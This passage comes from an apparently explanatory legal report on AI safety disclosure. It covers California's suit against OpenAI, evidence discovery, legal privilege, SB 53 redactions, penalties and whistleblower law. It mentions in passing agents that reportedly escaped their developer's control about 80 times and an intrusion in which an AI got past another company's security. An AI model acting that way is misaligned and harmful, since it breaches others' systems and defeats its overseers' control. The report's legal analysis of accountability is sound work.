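California says it got that number but little else. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow, the company says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state points to the June break-in at an Australian government health statistics portal.

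The lawsuit came 47 days after the September subpoena. Large companies often take longer than that to deliver their documents, in batches, so a slow start would prove little. A refusal to list known incidents would mean more, because OpenAI must have had some kind of list to arrive at a figure above 80. The letters between the two sides' lawyers would show whether OpenAI was slow or refused.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state was singling out one company when all the leading developers have reported the same difficulty, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He also told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps may count in OpenAI's favour when a court considers remedies, but they don't answer the deception claim, which depends on what the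 company told people before July and what it knew at the time.

The state brings two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it has to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular person lost money. The public nuisance claim alleges that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on connected computers. California courts have upheld a nuisance claim against paint companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, so evidence of what OpenAI knew could matter to both claims. The title page does not cite SB 53 or its ban on false statements, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

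California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. NPR reported that the state asked for damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and equitable relief. An order could be urgent if OpenAI's own precautions are short-lived. The company paused training its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, according to the state.

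No court has yet ruled on any of this, but the suit improves California's access to documents straight away. In the state's courts, a plaintiff can normally start requesting documents ten days after serving a complaint, and an attempt to have the case dismissed doesn't automatically stop discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened".

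### Court-ordered disclosure under EU product liability law

Most European countries have nothing like American discovery. A person who blames a product for an injury has usually had to prove the defect without seeing the manufacturer's files. The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes that for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the directive into national law by that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

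Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant. If the defendant fails to disclose what the court ordered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption, but the evidence it withheld may be the best evidence for doing so.

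Suppose a teenager in Spain suffers kidney damage in 2027 after following a chatbot's medical advice, and the parents have the conversation and the hospital records. A court could order the developer to disclose its internal tests of that model version's medical advice. If the developer refuses, the parents no longer have to prove a defect. They still have to prove the injury and, normally, that the advice caused it. However, a court can presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

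The developer's public claims also matter, because the directive requires courts to consider how a company presents a product when they decide how much safety people were entitled to expect. Advertising reliable medical safeguards therefore raises the standard the company must meet.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property, and lost personal data. A company that bought access because of a false 99% figure would have to use other laws. A chatbot released in November 2026 falls under the old rules unless the developer later modifies it substantially. The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that lawfully deleted its test records years earlier might have nothing to hand over. The directive doesn't specify whether a court should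 then presume a defect.

### How produced documents reach the public

Handing a document to an opponent or an official doesn't make it public. The FTC must protect confidential information and normally can't release what it obtains through a civil investigative demand. Documents usually reach the public when someone files them in court, shows them to a jury, or agrees to release them in a settlement.

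In a 1963 memo, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 its chief executive told Congress that he believed nicotine wasn't addictive. The memo became public through a leak, and Brown & Williamson failed to stop the University of California from putting the leaked papers online.

Lawsuits then uncovered far more documents. Minnesota sued the industry in 1994 and obtained more than 30 million pages. A judge also made the companies hand over the computerised indexes their lawyers had built, and the state could hardly have searched so many pages without them. When Minnesota settled in 1998, the companies agreed to keep the documents in a public depository. Later that year, their settlement with 46 other states required them to post documents online. The university now holds more than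 14 million in a searchable archive. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on the industry's internal records in ruling that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

In November 2025, a court filing by school districts suing Meta described Project Mercury, an internal 2020 study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project. The filing alleges that Meta later told Congress it had no way to measure whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta said it stopped the work because the method was flawed. That concern is reasonable, since people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do.

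The first trials followed early in 2026, in Los Angeles and New Mexico. Jurors in Los Angeles saw an unpublished study by Meta and the University of Chicago, which found that parental supervision made little difference to how well teenagers controlled their social media use. Meta had been promoting supervision tools to parents. In March both juries found against the company.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has also begun to make internal evidence public. In October 2025, the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified about a 52-page memo to board members that accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. The transcript was public within weeks. Teri Olle, an advocate who wants California to revisit its agreement with OpenAI over the company's structure, said in an Economic Security Project release that the case was "unearthing new evidence" about OpenAI's nonprofit status.

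### Protective orders and settlements

A protective order is a judge's instruction that limits who can see documents exchanged in a lawsuit. Companies routinely ask for one before they hand over any documents, and the other side often agrees because doing so gets them the documents sooner. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a judge could bar a newspaper from publishing what the paper had learned through discovery in its own case.

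A company has a harder time keeping documents secret as a lawsuit advances. In the federal courts that cover California, it needs to show "good cause" to protect documents that the parties have only exchanged. To seal a document attached to a major motion, it generally has to show "compelling reasons." Exhibits at trial are normally public. A test record that a developer hands over in March might stay secret until someone attaches it to a motion in October, or permanently if the case ends before then.

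Companies often settle before a jury sees their internal files. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms, the Florida case over a teenager's death. The judge had let product-liability and several other claims proceed, but no jury saw the companies' files. TikTok and Snap settled shortly before the Los Angeles trial, so its jurors heard about Meta's and YouTube's internal research instead.

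Some states limit this kind of secrecy. Since 1990, Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard. The state's suit against OpenAI is in state court, where a judge would have to decide whether a chatbot's faults count as a public hazard.

A settlement can also make internal documents public, as Minnesota's tobacco settlement did. If California settles with OpenAI, the state could insist on a public archive of the incident records. Transcripts that contain working attack methods would be much harder to publish safely than memos about nicotine, so someone would have to review and redact them first.

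## Claims of legal privilege and trade secrecy

A company that receives a subpoena or a discovery request may withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers and much of what it prepares for a lawsuit, even if the material is relevant. It can also ask for protection for its trade secrets. SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of the documents it publishes. None of these rules makes a test result secret just because it contradicts a public safety claim, but in practice they can make the result much harder to find.

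### What privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The leading case for companies is *Upjohn* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was paying foreign officials to win business. The company's top lawyer sent managers abroad a confidential questionnaire about the payments, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged, even those from employees too junior to act on the lawyer's advice. But it held that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so the tax authorities could still ask the same managers what they had paid.

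If an engineer gets past a safeguard in 30 of 200 attempts and writes to the company's lawyer for advice, the company can withhold the message. The engineer still has to say, if asked under oath, how many attempts succeeded. Attaching the test log to the message doesn't make the log privileged.

Work-product protection covers material that a company, its lawyers or its consultants prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege. An opponent can get factual work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. This might be easy to show if the developer has since withdrawn the model. Judges rarely order a company to reveal its lawyers' own opinions of a case.

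A company that claims work-product protection for a document has to say that it expected a lawsuit when it made the document. That expectation also starts its duty to preserve evidence. A developer can't easily argue that it expected litigation in May, when its lawyers ordered a report, but not in June, when a server deleted the transcripts.

Many safety documents have both a legal and a business purpose. To decide whether such a document is privileged, the federal appeals court that covers California asks which purpose was primary. Since 2014, the one in Washington, D.C. has required only that legal advice be one of the significant purposes. The Supreme Court took a case on this question but dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding, so the same memo could be privileged in Washington but not in San Francisco. Judges can also find only part of a document privileged. In a copyright case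 that authors brought against Meta over AI training, a September 2025 *Discovery Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the lawyers' advice in a disputed document as privileged, but not a non-lawyer's notes on business compliance.

Legal privilege may protect less in the EU than in the United States. In 2010 the EU's highest court held that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers aren't privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations, because an employed lawyer isn't independent enough. If the courts apply that rule to the AI Act, a developer's memo to its general counsel could be privileged in Alabama but not in an EU investigation.

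### The records of one evaluation

Take the second test of the biological-weapons safeguards in the running example.

| Record | Can the company withhold it in an American case? |
| --- | --- |
| Scores and transcripts | No. They are facts, whoever holds a copy. |
| The engineers' memo telling managers what happened | Usually not, even if they copied in a lawyer. |
| The engineers' answers to a lawyer who is checking whether the system card is lawful | Probably, though the facts can still come out in other records and in testimony. |
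| The lawyer's summary of the legal risk | Yes, unless the company gives up the privilege or used the advice to commit a fraud. |
| The report of an outside red team hired through the company's lawyers | It depends on why the company wanted the report and who read it. |

Data breach cases are the best guide to whether a company can withhold an investigation its lawyers commissioned. After hackers broke into the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report over in 2020. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work, the first payments came from a business budget, and about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant received copies. The bank couldn't show that the report would have been different without the prospect of lawsuits. The retailer Target had more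 success withholding its material in 2015 because it had run two investigations of its own breach, one for its lawyers and one for the business, and it withheld only material from the lawyers' investigation.

A red-team exercise before a model's release looks more like Capital One's report. The developer needs the results to decide whether to release the model, and it has probably promised such tests in its safety framework. A privilege claim is stronger if a family has already sued and the developer's lawyers hire testers to reproduce what the chatbot told the family's child.

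Legal privilege isn't among SB 53's grounds for redaction, so hiring testers through a lawyer shouldn't let a large developer leave a catastrophic-risk result out of the summary it publishes. But the summary doesn't have to include tests that the lawyers run outside the developer's framework, which gives a developer worried about bad results a reason to run the riskiest tests there.

### Routing research through lawyers

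American cigarette companies took this practice furthest. From the 1960s their lawyers helped choose which scientific projects the industry funded. In 2006 a federal judge ruled against the companies and found that lawyers had told scientists what to study and what not to study, and had made baseless claims of privilege. In Minnesota's lawsuit, the courts forced the companies to release about 39,000 documents they had called privileged. After Babel's *Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties*, an opinion essay, argues that Meta's lawyers followed their example.

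Few companies now go that far. More often, they copy a lawyer into an email or type "privileged" at the top, which has no legal effect by itself. The practice still helps keep documents from the other side, which sees only a log entry for each one and has to decide which of thousands to challenge.

In 2022, during its lawsuit against Meta over an alleged monopoly, the FTC reported Meta had conceded that more than half of the privilege claims in a sample were unfounded. A judge then ordered Meta to recheck 2,500 entries, according to Law & Crime's *Judge Orders Meta to Review Privilege Claims After FTC Reported 'Shocking' Concession* (2022). The FTC said that this was less than one percent of the total, so Meta must have made more than 250,000 claims.

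In 2026, plaintiffs in the federal litigation over whether social media harms teenagers also accused Meta of a "culture of privilege abuse". They pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use for withheld documents. In September the judge ordered Meta to review 300 of its privilege claims again (Atkins 2026, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). A month later, after the judge had refused to let Meta use an AI tool on the 170,000 documents in dispute, the company agreed to let an independent special master recheck potentially thousands of them (Atkins 2026, *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*). In November the plaintiffs asked for sanctions, alleging that Meta had wrongly withheld tens of thousands of documents until the court-ordered review (Clough 2026, *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL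 Judge Told*).

That last figure is an allegation, and a company reviewing millions of files will make honest mistakes. The delay is a problem either way, because a trial of claims by state attorneys general in the same litigation ended in August, and that jury could not consider anything Meta released in the autumn.

An opponent who suspects a company of claiming too much protection can ask the judge to read a withheld document privately. If the opponent suspects that the company used its lawyers to further a crime or fraud, the bar for such a review is "relatively low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge*.

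### The advice to Meta's researchers

Privilege doesn't cover communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. The law firm Sidley (2022) notes that this crime-fraud exception also applies to work product.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 for allegedly misleading consumers about harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four sets of messages between its researchers, then demanded them back in 2025 because they repeated lawyers' advice. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (23 October 2025) describes the messages. In two sets, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were at their stage of development, because government investigators could use them. A third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research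 on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth recounted advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

In 2021 a senior Meta executive publicly denied that the company commissions research and then brushes it "under the carpet". The District of Columbia argued that Meta couldn't say this in public and use privilege to withhold contrary evidence. Judge Yvonne Williams first addressed this argument and rejected it, because the executive had revealed no legal advice and wasn't seeking an advantage in court. Under her reasoning, a company can publicly contradict its lawyers' messages and still keep those messages secret.

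She then applied the crime-fraud exception. The lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work while Meta was facing related lawsuits in California. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice in order to obscure its liability, and ordered it to produce the documents within seven days. Probable cause is a low standard, and she expressly left open whether Meta had committed misconduct.

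Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). Williams refused to reconsider the order in January 2026. She said that Meta couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recast the messages (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026).

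Meta asked the District's appeals court to intervene, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice supported it in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). Their strongest argument is that nearly all advice about reducing legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove. Lawyers routinely tell staff not to write "this is negligence" in their notes, because the writer may be guessing. If that counts as obscuring liability, little legal advice would stay privileged. The appeals court refused Meta's request on 16 July. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the judge's conclusion, so its refusal does not mean it endorsed that conclusion.

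Two California courts have ruled the other way on the same four documents. As Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, the federal court kept the lawyers' advice secret but ordered Meta to produce the versions of the study and slides that predate the lawyers' comments. It reasoned that no evidence is lost if the plaintiffs can compare the versions, and said it could reconsider if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. The state court in Los Angeles held that advice on the direction of future research, or on whether to publish findings, stays privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

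The California approach seems better for edits. If a lawyer has "85%" removed from a draft system card, the version history shows what changed and when, so an opponent hardly needs the lawyer's reasons. The approach helps much less when a lawyer talks a team out of running a test, because there is no earlier version to compare.

A 2023 presentation shown at the states' trial in August 2026 had originally stated that content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders drew two and a half times as many teenagers as adults. A company lawyer told staff to remove such figures to "limit" Instagram head Adam Mosseri's "exposure to this information", according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. The design director, Francesco Fogu, testified that he was surprised, but that he could report the figures aloud and they stayed in linked documents. Mosseri said that he couldn't remember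 ever encouraging people to bring him less information (ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026)). The trial ended the next day, when the judge approved a settlement in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026).

Shielding an executive in this way could matter under SB 53's good-faith exemption. A chief executive who never saw the 30 successes might sincerely repeat the 99% figure. But the company would struggle to argue that the statement was reasonable if its own lawyers had removed the 30 successes from the briefing. It would also risk losing the privilege if it cited their advice as proof of good faith, because a company generally can't rely on legal advice in its defence and keep that advice secret.

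Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement asked why it had deleted datasets of pirated books. OpenAI answered that it wasn't using them, and later claimed that its reasons were privileged. The authors argued that OpenAI had waived the privilege by giving a reason and by defending itself as an innocent infringer. The court granted their request for documents in part, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

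### A privilege for candid reviews

Some companies have asked courts to protect candid internal reviews from disclosure even when no lawyer was involved. This proposed "self-critical analysis" privilege goes back to a 1970 case in which a federal court in Washington protected the minutes of hospital meetings about a patient's death. Courts that have considered it since generally set four conditions: the company was examining itself critically, the public has a strong interest in such reviews, disclosure would discourage them, and the company expected the review to stay confidential and kept it confidential.

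An AI developer's review of a failed safeguard might meet all four conditions, but most federal courts refuse to recognise the privilege. In 1990 the Supreme Court declined to create a similar privilege for universities' confidential reviews of their professors. In 1992 the appeals court covering California refused to protect a ship operator's routine safety reviews in a suit by an injured crew member. The court thought companies would keep reviewing their safety anyway, because accidents and lawsuits are expensive. These reviews are also often the only proof of what a company knew.

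The argument for the privilege is that engineers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their reviews will write less, or will phone a colleague instead. Alabama's demand for the name of every OpenAI employee who has objected to a test makes that worry more reasonable than it was in 1992. Nobody can count the reviews that people decided not to write, so courts and companies are both partly guessing about how often this happens.

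In 2005 Congress protected the analyses that hospitals prepare for outside patient-safety organisations but left patients' medical records open to discovery. A similar law for AI could protect an engineer's opinion of why a safeguard failed while leaving the scores and transcripts available. It would have to lift the protection when a company's public claims contradict that opinion, or it would hide the most useful evidence in a deception case. Laws that reward companies for auditing themselves are another way to encourage candour.

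### Redactions under SB 53

The California Legislature let developers redact their published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Developers must give the "character and justification" of each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years.

It is unclear how much a developer has to say about what it withholds. A developer could explain what is missing and why, as in "We removed the prompts from the biological tests because they would help attackers." But the Act has no minimum standard that would plainly rule out a statement as vague as "We removed certain sensitive information."

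Companies can stretch trade secrecy more easily than other grounds for withholding evidence. A trade secret must be valuable because competitors don't know it, and the company must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A method of training a safeguard can easily qualify, and so can knowledge of methods that failed. The fact that attackers got past a safeguard in 15% of attempts is a poor candidate, because most of its value to the company comes from customers not knowing it. Under American chemical law, a company generally can't keep a health and safety study confidential once the Environmental Protection Agency has it, though it can still keep secret how it makes the chemical. SB 53 has no similar rule for safety results.

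Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse a subpoena, because a judge can usually deal with it through a protective order. California's evidence code recognises a privilege for trade secrets only if allowing the privilege won't "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice".

The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and nobody checks them before publication. The Act doesn't require the developer to send the state an unredacted copy. The attorney general can demand the full text later and sue if a redaction was improper, but first needs some reason to suspect that it was. That reason may be most likely to come from an employee who has read the full version. The European AI Office is better placed because signatories to the Code of Practice must give it their Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

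### Dangerous details

Some test records are dangerous to publish, such as prompts that got past a biological-weapons safeguard. A description of a weakness in a test environment could also help an outsider or another AI agent exploit it.

The risk of revealing a working attack also gives companies an effective excuse to withhold embarrassing figures. Few outsiders can tell which of the two a redacted paragraph contains, and officials don't want to be responsible for publishing an attack.

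A developer can resolve most cases by correcting its claim with the figures and withholding the prompts. The figures show attackers which product is worth attacking, but a developer that has already published a favorable figure, such as 99%, can hardly argue that success rates are too dangerous to print. Readers can detect selective disclosure without seeing the redacted text by checking whether the developer publishes figures when they are good and redacts the same kinds of figures when they are bad.

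The danger of disclosing information can also fade over time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to revisit a redaction after fixing the problem, so a paragraph it had good reason to hide can stay hidden permanently. Adding a review date to each redaction would take a developer almost no effort.

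## Who enforces the duties and what a breach costs

A developer faces consequences for a false or missing test summary only if an official, a court opponent or an employee catches it later, and the penalties vary greatly from one law to another.

| Law | Who can act | What they must prove | The most it can cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A large developer made a materially false or misleading statement, broke its own framework, or failed to publish or report something | $1 million per violation |
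| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois's AI safety act, phased in from January 2027 | Illinois's attorney general | Much the same | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A provider broke its duties intentionally or negligently | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
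| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and local prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | $2,500 per violation, which only public prosecutors can claim; court orders; restitution |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | FTC | A deceptive or unfair practice | Usually an order; then about $53,000 for each breach of the order |
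| Securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors | A material misstatement and, for fraud, intent or recklessness | Investors' losses, plus SEC penalties |

Courts can also punish the loss of evidence during a lawsuit, in the worst cases by deciding the case against the company.

Under California's SB 53, the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York follows the same model and expressly rules out private suits, according to IRMI. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same maximum fines for Illinois as for New York. Illinois's ban on false statements takes effect in January 2027, and most of its other duties take effect a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

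SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the Act but owes no penalty under it. The clause also doesn't cover breaches of the duty to keep redacted text for five years. California's attorney general could still pursue either breach under the Unfair Competition Law.

Under SB 53, the state has to show that a breach more likely than not occurred, but not that anyone was hurt or that the company meant to mislead. A developer that relies on the good-faith exemption will probably have to prove that it qualifies, because California courts usually put that burden on whoever claims an exemption.

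Private plaintiffs can't sue for breaches of SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They might be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law instead, since California courts have let people use it to enforce statutes that give them no right to sue, unless the statute forbids that. SB 53 reserves only its own penalty to the attorney general. Nobody has won an SB 53 case this way yet, and a plaintiff who did could get a court order and restitution but no penalties.

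### Counting violations

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $75,000 a minute. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so the total in a case would depend on how the court counts them.

Suppose a developer publishes a false 99% figure in a system card and repeats it in a blog post and two interviews. A court could count this as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as four, with a maximum of $4 million. If it counted each day the system card stayed online as a violation, the maximum would reach $200 million after 200 days. That reading is harder to defend, because legislators who want daily fines usually write "per day" into the statute.

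The maximum penalty per violation is much lower under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53, and it takes 400 violations to match the maximum for one SB 53 violation. The total can still be far larger because courts may count violations by the number of people a misleading claim reached or the number of documents that contained it. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, and set a penalty of $1,250 for each.

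California's November suit names two OpenAI defendants, and each could owe the maximum for every violation. If the court counted the 80 or so times OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, the two together could owe up to about $400,000, or five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted a million Californian customers who had read a misleading assurance, they could owe up to $5 billion. Judges rarely impose penalties that large. They set the amount by considering how serious and deliberate the conduct was and what the defendant can afford, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

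### Europe, the FTC and investors

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, so the number of violations matters less than it would under a per-violation penalty. For OpenAI, whose 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, the cap would be about $390 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to correct a problem. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response, and it takes commitments made under the Code of Practice into account. The EU's top court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

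The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it also can't go straight to federal court for refunds, and the slower route that remains works mainly against dishonest conduct. The FTC normally gets a 20-year order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. An AI developer's first FTC case might therefore cost it little money, but its later safety claims would carry much more risk.

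Investors can sue for larger sums without waiting for a regulator. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the shareholder suit over the Google+ bug. Investors could bring the same kind of suit against Anthropic if it hid a bad safety finding and its share price fell when the finding became public.

### The record so far

Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, California's attorney general hasn't announced a suit for penalties under the Act or any outcome of the Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

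The Midas Project made a stronger complaint in September, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
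- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra. None of the three system cards gives a tier. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described its older Preparedness Framework, which it used for these models, as the foundation of its approach, and the May document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

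That defence could work for cyberattacks and weapons, since the cards report tests on both. It is weakest on loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI may never have made the promised assessment, which would violate its framework, or it may have made one without publishing a summary, which would violate SB 53's reporting rule. If a court counted every missing tier for every release, the maximum penalty would be $12 million for 12 violations, less than three hours of OpenAI's revenue.

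In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The July intrusion fits that description fairly well, so OpenAI in effect conceded that SB 53 didn't already require such monitoring.

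California's November suit against OpenAI doesn't cite SB 53 on its title page, although the Attorney General alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like a breach of the Act's framework duty. The older Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek orders that change how OpenAI runs its tests, and it covers statements unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The other state suits concern ChatGPT. Florida's complaint has ten counts, names Sam Altman personally, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation plus damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Texas seeks penalties and a court order under its deceptive-practices law, FOX 7 Austin reported. At least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed, according to the Associated Press. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI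 deceived anyone.

Some of these cases will soon have new lawyers in charge. Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Texas and Iowa in November, as Lau and colleagues note, and Iowa's outgoing attorney general led the August letter to OpenAI. The new attorneys general could drop or change what they inherit, but OpenAI has little reason to expect that, since Florida and Texas sued under Republicans and California under a Democrat.

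### Employees as a source of proof

The Midas Project based both of its complaints on comparisons of documents that OpenAI had published. Outsiders can find a missing tier that way, but not a bad test result that was never published. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives the government power to verify them. The report adds that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, officials will often learn that a claim is false only if an employee tells them.

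Whistleblower laws protect these employees from punishment, but they differ in which people and warnings they cover. The table compares the two California laws with New York's general law and a bill before Congress.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
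| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A suspected breach of any law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A manager or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer |
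| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Federal officials, Congress or a manager |

SB 53 protects warnings about danger only when the danger reaches the Act's catastrophic threshold, a limit that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises. The Act also protects reports that a developer has broken it, so a tester who believes that the 99% figure in a system card is misleading can take the matter to the attorney general without claiming that the danger is catastrophic.

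A communications officer who drafted the same card probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53, but section 1102.5 would protect them if they reported to the state that the card breaks the law. It would also protect an engineer who reports that the company deceives parents about its chatbot's medical advice, since deceiving consumers is illegal. A red-teamer at an outside firm has much less protection, because neither California law covers a developer's contractors. None of the laws in the table clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist first.

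SB 53 gives an employee punished for reporting several advantages in court. If she was dismissed, she has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order the company to take her back while the case runs. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether her dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence, and the order can't be suspended during an appeal. The company may have to pay her legal fees. The Act doesn't provide for damages, but she can still claim them under other state laws.

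Large developers must also send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses their anonymous internal channel. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Anonymity may offer little protection if only five people ran the test that a report describes. In that case, the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which covered employees can use under SB 53, may be safer.

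A dispute at OpenAI shows the limits of California's protection. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. Child safety isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the Act's favourable burden of proof would apply only if she had also reported a breach of the Act. Section 1102.5 has a similar burden of proof, but it would apply only if she had reported something she reasonably thought was illegal.

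New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but section 740 already protects people, including contractors, who warn about serious dangers, even when no law has been broken. Section 740 doesn't require a developer to set up an anonymous channel or tell its staff about the RAISE Act.

The federal bill would extend similar protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical version as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse unless this Congress passes it by 3 January. It would give employees six years to bring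 a claim but no reward for reporting.

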